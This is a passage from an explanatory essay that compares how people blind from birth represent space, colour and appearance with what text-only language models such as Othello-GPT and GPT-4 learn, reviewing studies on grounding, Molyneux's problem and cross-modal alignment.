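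Measurements of brain structure are even harder to interpret. In *Hippocampal Subfield Volumetry and Navigation in Congenital Blindness*, Chebat, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that 12 people blind from birth had a smaller left hippocampus than sighted people, even after adjusting for total brain size. *Gray matter volume increase in the retrosplenial/posterior cingulate cortices* (2025) cites other studies that found larger hippocampi in blind people, especially on the right. Its own results show extra grey matter in blind footballers, in regions that help people work out where they are.

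Chebat and colleagues also reanalysed how well the participants learned to get through an obstacle course. Everyone wore a blindfold and used a device that turned camera images into patterns of mild electrical stimulation on the tongue. Blind participants avoided 33% of obstacles in training and 54% in the test, while sighted participants avoided 45% and then 60%. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. This shows that people blind from birth can quickly learn to use new spatial information, although avoiding an obstacle directly ahead doesn't require a map of the building.

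### Why large spaces are harder

*Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (Chen and Monroy, 2026) reviews evidence that blind people tend to do as well as sighted people in small spaces, such as a room, but often have more difficulty in large ones, such as a shopping centre or a city. Sight can show the arrangement of many distant things at once. Without it, people have to explore a space one part at a time, usually locating things relative to their own bodies, and then fit the parts together from memory. A larger space has more parts to fit together, so there are more chances for error.

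Hearing provides a small-scale example of how people can locate things well but judge their arrangement poorly. Bleau and colleagues mention several studies in which blind people were better than blindfolded sighted people at locating a sound to the left or right. Yet blind adults do worse at *spatial bisection*, in which they hear three sounds from different places and judge whether the middle one came from closer to the first or the last. *Early Visual Deprivation Severely Compromises the Auditory Sense of Space* (Vercillo, Burr and Gori, 2016) found that blind children between 9 and 14 also have severe difficulty with this task.

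Egocentric coding is still spatial, despite these difficulties. A person who remembers that the kitchen is ten steps ahead and the stairs are five steps to the left has recorded distances and directions. By keeping track of their own movements, they can work out where the kitchen and the stairs are relative to each other. The result may be less accurate over long distances, but its format differs from that of a list of arbitrary labels.

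Chen and Monroy therefore think differences in strategy explain the gaps better than a basic deficit does. They note that blind people who use strategies like those of sighted people often perform within the sighted range. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, since people with better spatial abilities may find those strategies easier to use.

Lack of experience is another likely cause of difficulty in large spaces. Kitchin and colleagues cite a 1986 finding that at least 30% of people with blindness or visual impairment never left home alone, and most others kept to routes they knew. Someone who rarely explores a city has less chance to learn its layout, whatever their abilities. Most experiments took place in rooms and small mazes, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from lack of sight and how much from lack of practice.

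### When people use words

Early blind people often report solving spatial problems in words, whereas sighted people more often report picturing them. These reports might seem to suggest that early blind people have only a symbolic substitute for space.

The map experiments of Szubielska and colleagues show why that doesn't follow. Participants felt a raised map with a target on it, then placed a disc at the corresponding spot on an empty surface. The map could be up to three times larger or smaller than the surface. There are at least three ways to do this:

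- *Copy the absolute distance.* Errors should grow as the two sizes become more different, but response times should stay the same.
- *Enlarge or shrink a mental image.* Both errors and times should grow.
- *Use relative distance.* Neither should change much.

The results for early blind people fitted the use of relative distance. If a target is 2 cm from the left edge of a 10 cm map, it is one-fifth of the way across, so on a 30 cm surface the disc belongs 6 cm from the left edge. Szubielska and colleagues suggest that people can silently repeat a phrase such as "one-fifth from the left". Blind participants were as accurate as sighted ones and could be faster. The researchers had expected sighted and late blind people to enlarge or shrink a mental image, but the results didn't support this, so the difference in strategy between the groups is less clear than the theory predicted.

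The phrase "one-fifth from the left" describes a spatial relation in words. To produce it, a person has to compare two distances by touch, and to use it, they have to find the matching place on a surface of another size. The method works because the fraction preserves the spatial relation. If someone replaced the fractions with arbitrary names, such as "Tuesday" for one-fifth, a person would have to memorise a place for every name on every size of surface.

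Using words in one task doesn't show that people lack other ways to represent space. Sighted people often remember a route as "second left after the bank", even when they can also picture the street. People's reports of their own strategies can also be unreliable. Two of Carpenter and Eisenberg's blind students said that they looked for distinctive features instead of turning the letter in their minds, but their response times grew with the letter's angle of rotation in the same way as the other participants'.

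The better test is a problem whose answer isn't in the remembered words. Nobody had told Kelli how to get from the table to the basket, and a list of the routes she had walked didn't include it. Her success depended on combining those routes correctly, whether or not she also described them to herself.

### Lacking sight and lacking contact with space

People blind from birth can represent space, so spatial representation doesn't require sight. This doesn't establish that Othello-GPT can represent space too, because the network lacks much more than sight.

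When Kelli walked from her mother to the table, her muscles, joints and sense of balance gave her information about how far she went and how much she turned. She could add up these movements to keep track of where she was. If step *i* has length *d*<sub>*i*</sub> and direction θ<sub>*i*</sub>, her position relative to the start is

(Σ *d*<sub>*i*</sub> cos θ<sub>*i*</sub>, Σ *d*<sub>*i*</sub> sin θ<sub>*i*</sub>)

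She learned the lengths and angles through contact with the room. That contact could also reveal her mistakes, since she could walk to the wrong place and fail to find the basket. She learned the shapes of things by touch too, but not their colours. The token for C4 has no length, angle or shape attached to it, and Othello-GPT never acts on a board that could reveal its mistakes.

Blind people explore by touch and walking, one piece at a time, and they can combine the pieces into a layout. The network also receives its information one move at a time, so the important question is whether the pieces carry spatial information.

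Movement seems to contribute to spatial abilities even in children who can see. Chen and Monroy describe an experiment with 30 six-month-olds who couldn't yet move around by themselves. Researchers randomly chose some to practise with a wheeled walker. Afterwards, these infants were better than the others at telling an object from its mirror image. Such experiments are more informative than comparing infants who already crawl with those who don't, because crawlers and non-crawlers might differ in other ways.

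Blind children may also have some innate preparation for learning about space, which Othello-GPT lacked. They usually reach, crawl and walk later than sighted children, so Kelli had probably practised exploring less than a sighted child of her age. Landau and colleagues argue that no environment could teach a child about space unless the child were already prepared to learn about it. This view fits experiments cited by Sigismondi and colleagues, in which rodents blind from birth developed place cells normally, although the cells fired less often.

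Evidence from blind people therefore can't show whether a list of moves is enough to learn a spatial representation. A closer human comparison would be someone who hears only Othello moves, with the names of the squares shuffled, and isn't told that there is a board. Even that person could draw on a lifetime of walking around rooms and handling objects, which might help them guess that the names stand for places on a grid.

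## Colour and appearance known only from language

A blind person who is told that a table is round and red can check the shape by touch, but not the colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that nobody can touch, smell or taste a colour. People blind from birth therefore have to learn about colour from what others say and what they can infer. This makes their knowledge of colour a closer parallel than their knowledge of space to what a language model learns from text alone.

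The parallel isn't exact, because blind people can connect colour words to their experience of heat, fruit and conversation, while a text-only model can connect them only to other words. The model does have a great many words to draw on. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, mention an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

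Blind people can learn more about colour from words than the philosopher John Locke thought. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that Kelli, the blind girl who found her own routes between toys, knew at the age of four that colours belong to physical objects and that only eyes can detect them. Locke thought that words could never be enough. In a passage from 1690, quoted in *Aligning sensations*, he describes a blind man who studies hard and announces that he finally understands scarlet, and that it is like the sound of a trumpet. Locke also supposed that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture.

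### A circle of colour names

If people judge how different various colours are, researchers can turn the judgements into a map by *multidimensional scaling*. Let *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the judged difference between colours *i* and *j*. The method looks for points *x*<sub>*i*</sub> such that

|*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>| ≈ *d*<sub>*ij*</sub>

For people with normal sight, the points form a circle with red between orange and violet, even though red and violet are at opposite ends of the spectrum.

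*Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) tested 16 students who were born blind, 16 who had gone blind at about 15 and 16 who could see. They judged only the names of colours. The map of the born-blind students' judgements was also a circle, in roughly the order of the spectrum. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2018) as further evidence that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of which colours are similar.

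Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked people to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Blind people as a group seem to know the broad arrangement of colours, but individuals know it less well.

When the colour-blind participants ranked colour names, their map was the full circle, but when they ranked colours they could see, it collapsed along the line from red to green. They therefore knew from language that red and green are far apart, although the two looked much alike to them.

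A circular map doesn't prove that anyone stores colours in a circle. Someone could remember a few facts, such as that orange is a reddish yellow, and work out each answer from them. The scaling method would then produce the circle from those answers, much as a probe can build a map from a model's separate country labels.

### Why red is hot and heavy

Blind people also share many of sighted people's associations with colours. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people matched tones to colour names. Those born blind chose much the same pitches as sighted people, but didn't distinguish red from green.

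Such associations could come from patterns in word use. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, tested this with word embeddings. In its simplest form, their method scores how "hot" red is by comparing its embedding **e** with the direction from "cold" to "hot":

score(red) = **e**<sub>red</sub> · (**e**<sub>hot</sub> − **e**<sub>cold</sub>)

The scores predicted the associations of both blind and sighted people. Embeddings trained on fiction did best, outperforming even GPT-4. The associations came mainly from indirect links. For example, "red" and "hot" can be linked because both appear near words like "ember", even if they don't often appear together.

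This shows that language contains enough information for people to learn the associations, but not that blind people learn them by tracking which words occur together.

### Thirty animals, sorted three ways

Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. The participants put similar animals in the same pile, judging one feature at a time. The researchers then correlated how often the blind participants put each pair of animals in the same pile with how often the sighted participants did.

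They also measured how easily sighted people could describe each feature. If *N* is the number of words that they used for an animal and *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often word *i* occurs, the score is

*D* = Σ *n*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

This is the chance that two of the words, picked at random, are the same.

| Feature | Ease of description | Blind group with sighted group | Blind individuals with sighted group | Sighted individuals with sighted group |
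|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though colour is the easiest feature of appearance to describe. This suggests that they didn't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, which would have led them to agree most about colour. They also disagreed with one another about colour, so they didn't share an alternative set of beliefs.

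Participants ranked animals by size and height in separate tasks. The blind and sighted groups' average rankings were almost identical, and 15 of the 20 blind participants ranked elephants above rhinos. Finer comparisons were harder, and only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. The blind participants' mistakes fit this well. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of inference doesn't work for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

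The argument against learning from descriptions is incomplete, however, because the researchers measured how well people can describe colours when asked, which may have little to do with how often they mention them. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, reply that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. Evidence from language models makes this plausible. According to Hauptman and colleagues, some smaller models give "green" as the colour of bananas, because people mention unusual colours more than usual ones. GPT-4 gets even obscure cases right, such as brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. So the facts do seem to be in the text, but perhaps too rarely for a person to learn them.

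Locke would have argued instead that "round" means as much to blind people as to anyone else because they have felt round things, whereas "white" connects, for them, only to other words. Kim and colleagues accept that their results can't rule out this explanation.

### Explaining colours nobody has seen

Knowing that bananas are yellow is a small part of understanding colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a 2021 study in which Kim and colleagues tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people on what colours are for. Only half of the blind group called bananas yellow, compared with almost all of the sighted group. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. Both groups also expected people to use a manufactured object, but not a natural one, in the same way as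 each other, so they didn't simply expect natural things to be more uniform in every way.

The researchers then described objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems called "Enly" that the islanders used for power. Participants guessed whether another object of the same kind would be the same colour. The two groups again gave similar answers, which they couldn't have remembered from anyone's description.

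Blind and sighted people also gave similar explanations for objects' colours. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. A blind person could be wrong about a colour and still explain it sensibly. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) recounts one answer that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat.

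To look for the same kind of reasoning in people and in GPT-4, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and the model how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, in which only the first object benefits from being colourful. Both groups and GPT-4 gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Blind individuals' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 on average with those of blind individuals and with those of sighted individuals.

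The differences within pairs are a stricter test. GPT-4's correlated at 0.60 with the blind group's but only 0.23 with the sighted group's, while the two human groups' correlated at 0.51 with each other. Perhaps GPT-4 and the blind participants drew on what people say about objects, while the sighted participants relied partly on objects they remembered. With only 30 pairs, however, much of the gap could be due to chance.

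The explanations show why a model's words should not be taken at face value. A blind participant said that colours in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention". GPT-4's explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen". It must have learned that phrase from people who had seen some. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what colours are for or relies on its much larger store of text.

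### Two kinds of colour knowledge

Brain scans suggest that knowledge of colour learned from language differs from knowledge gained through sight, even when both lead to the same answers. Striem-Amit, Bi and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people in a 2018 study. The Harvard Gazette (2019) reports that in people born blind, "red" produced activity in the same brain areas as "justice". In sighted people, the two concepts involve different areas, according to *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019).

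A sighted person presumably also knows some things about red from language, for instance that it stands for danger. Bi and colleagues argued in *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (2020) that the brain holds both knowledge from the senses and knowledge from language and reasoning. Blind people would then have one of the two forms of colour knowledge that sighted people have, rather than a makeshift replacement for both. A text-only model could have at most a counterpart of that one form.

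The scans don't show whether the language-based form arranges colours in anything like a circle.

### Colours and other senses in language models

Early models learned only a little about the arrangement of colours from text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the codes for 18 colour terms in three text-only models with CIELAB, a standard space in which distances match how different colours look. It measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two lists of similarities are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. When the terms appeared in matching sentences, the best layer of the model BERT scored 0.24, which means its codes and CIELAB agreed about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours was more alike. Simple word embeddings scored 0.23, so BERT's more complex processing added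 little on this measure. Shuffling the colours removed the match, so it wasn't an accident of the method.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to rate how similar two colours, tones or tastes were, and found a much closer match with people's ratings than work from two years earlier had. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sound of different instruments. When colours were mapped by GPT-4's similarity ratings, they formed the colour wheel.

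The colour result is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompts named each colour by a code such as #FF0000, whose three pairs of digits give the amounts of red, green and blue light. Colours with similar codes tend to look similar, so the codes reveal much of how the colours are arranged, just as splitting "C4" into "C" and "4" would reveal much of the layout of an Othello board. The human colour ratings also came from older published work, which may have been in the training text. The pitch and consonant ratings were new, which makes those results more convincing.

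Xu and colleagues collected ratings of about 4,442 words from four models and compared them with ratings from people. Some types of rating were not directly about the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience something through a given sense, or through actions with a given part of the body. For each type, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of types of rating for which they found no evidence that it did.

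| Model | Images in training | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The two text-only models fell short on every sensory and motor rating. This is consistent with the high correlations for pitch and colour, because the tasks differ. Text often describes how tones or colours relate to each other, but rarely how much of a person's experience of a flower involves the hands. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe such things, or that learning them requires a body. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

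These models are now old, but most newer ones also learn from images, and it is unclear whether GPT-4 did. Hauptman and colleagues say that the version they used learned only from text, whereas Xu and colleagues and Marjieh and colleagues say that GPT-4's training included images.

More recent studies still find uneven results. *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025) compared how people and a GPT model matched colours with abstract concepts and unfamiliar words. According to Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, colour-blind and colour-seeing adults gave very similar answers, while GPT's were consistent but quite different from both. This may mean that seeing colours matters for new associations. But most colour-blind people see many colours, so their answers can't show what they would have learned from language alone. In *Estimating human color-concept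 associations from multimodal language models*, the correlation between GPT-4's answers and people's ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts, and GPT-4 did best on concepts with a few specific colours.

### What a matching arrangement leaves open

People who see colours, people who have never seen any and models that have only read about them can all produce something like the colour circle. Finding the circle in a new system therefore can't show that the system learned it from sensory experience. The clearest evidence comes from colour-blind people, who produce a different circle from colour names than from the colours they see.

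The colour circle is evidence against one kind of symbolic substitute, a set of isolated facts such as "bananas are yellow". A system with only such facts would have no basis for judging orange closer to red than to green. A system can learn colour relations from words, but the resulting representation could be organised like the colours without being connected to them.

Fine detail might be better evidence of a sensory source. Kim and colleagues point out that words divide a continuous range into a few categories, so cherries and raspberries are both "red". Anyone who has seen both can say which is closer to the colour of a tomato. A system that matched people's judgements on thousands of such comparisons probably didn't learn them from ordinary descriptions, although colour codes in text could have supplied some of the answers.

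### What someone who has never seen red is missing

Someone who knows colour only from language may lack the experience of seeing it. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that Mary learns something when she first sees red, so there is more to know about colour vision than the physical facts. On this view, a blind person could know every relation between colours and still not know what red is like.

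Critics accept that Mary gains something but dispute what it is. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* argues that Mary already sees black, white and grey through her cones, the same cells in the eye that respond to red. Seeing red would then be more like feeling an unfamiliar temperature than discovering a new kind of fact. Someone born blind lacks the working sense as well as the exposure, but they too are missing a connection to the world rather than a piece of theory.

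Others doubt that the blind person's understanding is missing anything important. Alfonso Caramazza, who worked on the 2018 brain study, says in Medical Xpress (2019) that blind people "do know what red means", in the way that anyone comes to know what justice means. He sets aside the private experience of red as something scientists don't know how to study. Marina Bedny, who worked on all the studies with Kim, describes to the National Eye Institute (2021) the opposing intuition that a blind person could memorise that tomatoes are red but would lack any deeper understanding. The island experiment is good evidence against that intuition, but it isn't evidence about experience, so it doesn't affect Jackson's argument.

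Learning about colour only from language also leaves a practical gap, whatever theory of experience is correct. A person born blind can know that red clashes with pink but be unable to tell which of two shirts is red. Colour knowledge may also play a smaller part in blind people's everyday thinking. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them. *Non-visual colour* reports interviews with people without colour vision. Participants who had never seen colours found them more abstract than did those who once had. Yet all the participants had favourite colours, and they valued knowing about colour because it let them take part in the sighted world.

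This practical gap bears most directly on grounding. A blind person can hold up a shirt and ask a friend what colour it is, and the answer ties the word "red" to that shirt. The link depends on the friend's sight, but the shirt is a particular object that the blind person can feel, keep and wear again. A text-only model may have read about millions of red shirts, but it has never had a particular shirt whose colour it could ask about.

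## Carrying a learned structure over to a new sense

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which by looking if he gained sight. Molyneux's own answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux’s Problem*, was no, because the man would not yet have learned how the things he had felt should look. Locke agreed, at least about the man's first sight of them. Leibniz thought the man could work it out. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* (Clarke, 2016) gives one way he could do so, by comparing symmetries. A cube seen face on has four axes of symmetry and a sphere has infinitely many.

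The question separates two ways of knowing shapes. A person whose code for a cube is organised like a cube could match it to anything else with the same organisation, while someone who had only linked names to how shapes feel in the hand would have to learn a new link for every shape.

### Children who gain sight

In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues tested five people aged 8 to 17 who were born blind and had just had eye surgery. Before the surgery, they could tell light from dark but couldn't make out shapes. Within two days of the surgery, they examined a toy block and then picked the same block out of two.

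| Examined by | Picked out by | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Touch | 98% |
| Sight | Sight | 92% |
| Touch | Sight | 58% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the last result is close to chance. Three of the five later repeated the touch-to-sight test with new blocks, without any training in between. They got about 80% right, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See, Do They Know What They’re Looking At?* Two had improved within a week. The third took the second test almost five months after the first, so the evidence for improvement within days comes from two children.

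Held and colleagues took the first result as a probable "no" to Molyneux's question. In *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, Schwenkler (2012) objected that the children may not have seen the blocks well enough for a fair test. The children's 92% score at matching blocks by sight alone doesn't settle this, because, as *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* explains, a child could match two views of a block by something as simple as the number of lines, without seeing its shape.

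Simpler shapes might make the test fairer, but Clarke points out that they also make it easier to reason out the answer. A child who sees four unconnected corners could infer that they belong to the square and not the circle. Success would then show reasoning rather than a code for space shared by sight and touch. Clarke mentions a man who said "I am still guessing" and still relied on such reasoning two years after surgery.

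The quick improvement also has more than one possible explanation. Held and colleagues doubt that the children learned to see whole objects in a few days, since other work suggests that this takes months. They think it more likely that the children learned how simple features, such as corners and curves, look and feel. That would explain their success with new blocks, which have familiar corners.

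Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, tested two boys born with cataracts in both eyes. Each matched touch to sight in 9 of 10 trials, a score that guessing would equal or beat only about 1% of the time. But both could see a moving hand before surgery, and they took the test four or five days after it, so they could have learned a good deal by then. A third boy, born with a cataract in only one eye, got just 6 out of 10 although his other eye was good, so a score from ten trials is evidently only a rough guide to what a child can do.

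Animals allow a cleaner test. For *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in darkness next to either smooth or bumpy cubes. A day later the chicks saw light for the first time, with a cube of each kind in opposite corners. Of the time they spent near either cube, chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% near the smooth one, compared with 45% for chicks raised with bumpy cubes. The link between touch and sight therefore doesn't always depend on experiencing both together.

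The philosopher Gareth Evans noted that a newly sighted person might recognize shapes they knew by touch without having a shared code for space, because a hard-wired association could make the sight of a square bring to mind the feel of one. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* discusses this argument and cautions that failures may reveal little about how sight and touch are related in everyone else, since people who have just gained sight may represent shapes differently from people who have always seen.

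### A compass turned the wrong way round

A language model's counterpart to gaining sight is receiving a few examples that connect its words to something outside ordinary text. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tried this with GPT-3 and four smaller models in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They wrote small grids of 0s containing a single 1, and labelled each grid with a word for the 1's position, such as "left" or "northeast". They also paired colour names with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light.

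In one test, the model was given 20 labelled grids and had to label a new one. In a harder test, the labels covered only part of the range. For example, the model might be given examples of north, east and northeast and then have to recognise south.

A model might have memorised the answers, because the web is full of tables that pair colour names with codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds. For example, the examples in a rotated world could label the right-hand edge "north" and the bottom edge "east". Memorised pairings then give wrong answers, but the relations between directions are intact, so a model can still infer that the left-hand edge is "south".

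A model might score well in both the original and rotated worlds just by picking up the format of the task, so Patel and Pavlick also scrambled the worlds by assigning the names at random. This keeps the words and the number of examples the same but removes the relations, so a model that relies on those relations should do badly. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right.

| Task | Random word of the right type | Original | Rotated | Scrambled |
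|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up etc. in new grids | 16% | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| Compass directions in new grids | 13% | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Left, up etc., words not in the examples | 16% | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions not in the examples | 13% | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours not in the examples | 0% | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the original ones, and much worse in the scrambled ones. We'd expect this if GPT-3 carried over relations learned from text. The smaller models mostly did no better than chance.

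The transfer was far from complete, however. On a compass, once an example shows where north is, the only open question is which side is east, and a second example settles every other direction. A system that fully used the relations would need only two examples, but GPT-3 named 30% of the missing directions correctly. Lenient marking also raised the colour scores, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". This may be why GPT-3 got 11% even in the scrambled colour world, where the examples contain no information about the missing names.

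These scores are mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 dates from 2020, but the controls are still appropriate. The larger limitation is that the "worlds" were themselves text, so the experiment tested transfer to a new notation more than to a new sense. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that strings of digits can't capture the detail of a real image.

### Matching two Othello models without a board

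Yuan and Søgaard make a stronger claim about Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", by which they mean that a model trained only on moves can identify the right board positions without labelled examples. They present this as a counterexample to the view that a model trained on one kind of data can't solve the symbol grounding problem.

What they aligned was one move-trained model with another. They ran two models on the same games, took the activations from the last layer of each, and looked for a table of weights *W* that turns one set, *F*₁, into the other, *F*₂:

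*W*\* = argmin<sub>*W*</sub> ‖*WF*₁ − *F*₂‖

The supervised version uses pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. Without these pairs, the unsupervised version trains a separate network to identify which model each set of activations came from, and adjusts *W* until the network can't. Further steps then refine the match. The final score is the average cosine similarity between matched activations.

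The procedure never uses a board or a picture of one. A good match would show that two models learned similar things from the same lists of moves, but it couldn't connect either model to a board.

The scores are also hard to interpret. They measure similarity, not accuracy, and range from 69% to 97% in the results table, for models trained on only 20,000 games. The best-matched pair, Bart and Mistral, scored 97% on random games, although about a third of each model's top predictions there were illegal. Their similarity can't come from a shared, accurate record of the board. In several cases the unsupervised score was higher than the supervised one, which is odd if the score measures correct matches, since the supervised method has strictly more information.

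The method doesn't account for the board's symmetries either, so even a perfect match between random games and a real board could map C5 to D6, E3 or F4. Yuan and Søgaard mention the board's rotational symmetry only as a reason whole games are hard to predict.

Their other spatial evidence comes from the codes for individual squares. In example positions from their two best models, the code for the predicted move was most similar to the code for an adjacent square. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples rather than a count over all squares. Neighbouring squares also tend to fill at similar times, which could make their codes similar.

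Yuan and Søgaard also trained versions of the seven models that had already learned from ordinary text, which contains plenty of information about boards and grids. With 20,000 random Othello games, six of the seven made more illegal moves than versions that started from scratch. Whatever those six had learned about space from text didn't help them with Othello.

### Adding pictures of the board

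In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced VisOthello, a model that receives the moves of a human game and a picture of the board after each move. They compared it with a model of the same basic design that receives only the moves, and with an image network that receives only the current picture. The table shows how often each model predicted a legal move when trained from scratch.

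| Training games | Moves only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 60.8% | 90.8% |
| 3,000 | 90.8% | 71.3% | 93.9% |
| 10,000 | 91.8% | 81.7% | 94.2% |
| 20,000 | 93.1% | 88.9% | 93.6% |

The pictures added between zero and three percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning from both moves and pictures is more efficient, but the part of VisOthello that processes images had already trained on all 20,000 games, even in the row for 1,000 games. The gain is small given that the pictures show who owns every disc, which is the hardest thing to work out from the moves. Linear probes recovered the board with an F1 score of 78% from VisOthello and 62% from the moves-only model, but VisOthello had the board in its input.

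Chen and colleagues also rotated the test games by 180 degrees, which keeps every game legal. VisOthello still predicted legal moves 91–93% of the time, while the picture-only network fell to 28–35%. Chen and colleagues credit the combination of images and moves for this stability, but the moves-only model was just as stable, at 90–93%. The robustness therefore came from the moves rather than the images.

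The stability of the moves-only model may be the most interesting result here. If the training games had covered all orientations equally, a rotated picture would have been familiar, and the picture-only network should have handled it. Its collapse suggests that some orientations were rare. If so, the moves-only model applied what it had learned on one side of the board to the other, which it couldn't have done with a separate rule for each square. Counting the orientations in the training games would show whether some were rare.

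The same study compares a network that learned only from moves with one that learned only from pictures, which is the comparison needed for Yuan and Søgaard's claim. With paired examples, the similarity between the two networks rose from 25% before training to 34% after 20,000 games. Two different moves-only models were already 86% similar before training, and their similarity fell to 63% afterward. Models that read the same moves can therefore be highly similar without knowledge of Othello. The rise between moves and pictures is better evidence of shared structure, though the match is still weak.

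### Words, pictures and sounds

*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) compared how language models trained on ordinary text represent words with how 14 vision models represent pictures of the same things. Within each family of language models, the larger models' representations were arranged more like those of the vision models. A mapping between the two sets of representations could find the right word for many pictures.

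Adding images doesn't necessarily improve what a model knows. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions in text about the senses, such as which way the opening of a "7" faces after a 45-degree turn. In four cases, they compared a text-only model with a vision-language model built on top of it. Training on images raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average. For the largest pair, the scores were 62.3% and 63.9%, while people got 86%.

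These models had learned enough from pictures to answer questions about them, but little of this seems to have carried over to questions in words. Molyneux asked about transfer in the opposite direction. Newer models may do better.

A change of prompt can also bring a text-only model closer to a vision model, as Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*. They gave the model captions and the vision model the matching images. For each item *i*, they found its *k* nearest neighbours in the language model, *N*(*i*), and in the vision model, *N*′(*i*), and measured the average overlap across all *n* items:

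alignment = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*(*i*) ∩ *N*′(*i*)| / *k*

Prompting the model to imagine seeing what the caption described raised its overlap with the vision model and lowered its overlap with an audio model. Prompting it to imagine hearing had the opposite effect. Without either prompt, the nearest neighbours of the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a rice dish, included a lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the prompt to "see", they were mostly other foods.

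The effect depends on what the model writes. Wang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over a continuation of about 128 tokens, in which it described the fried rice and the omelette. When they used only the activations for the caption, the prompts lowered the overlap. The overlap also fell when they removed the sensory words from the continuations or added random visual words to the captions, so the descriptions had to fit the scene.

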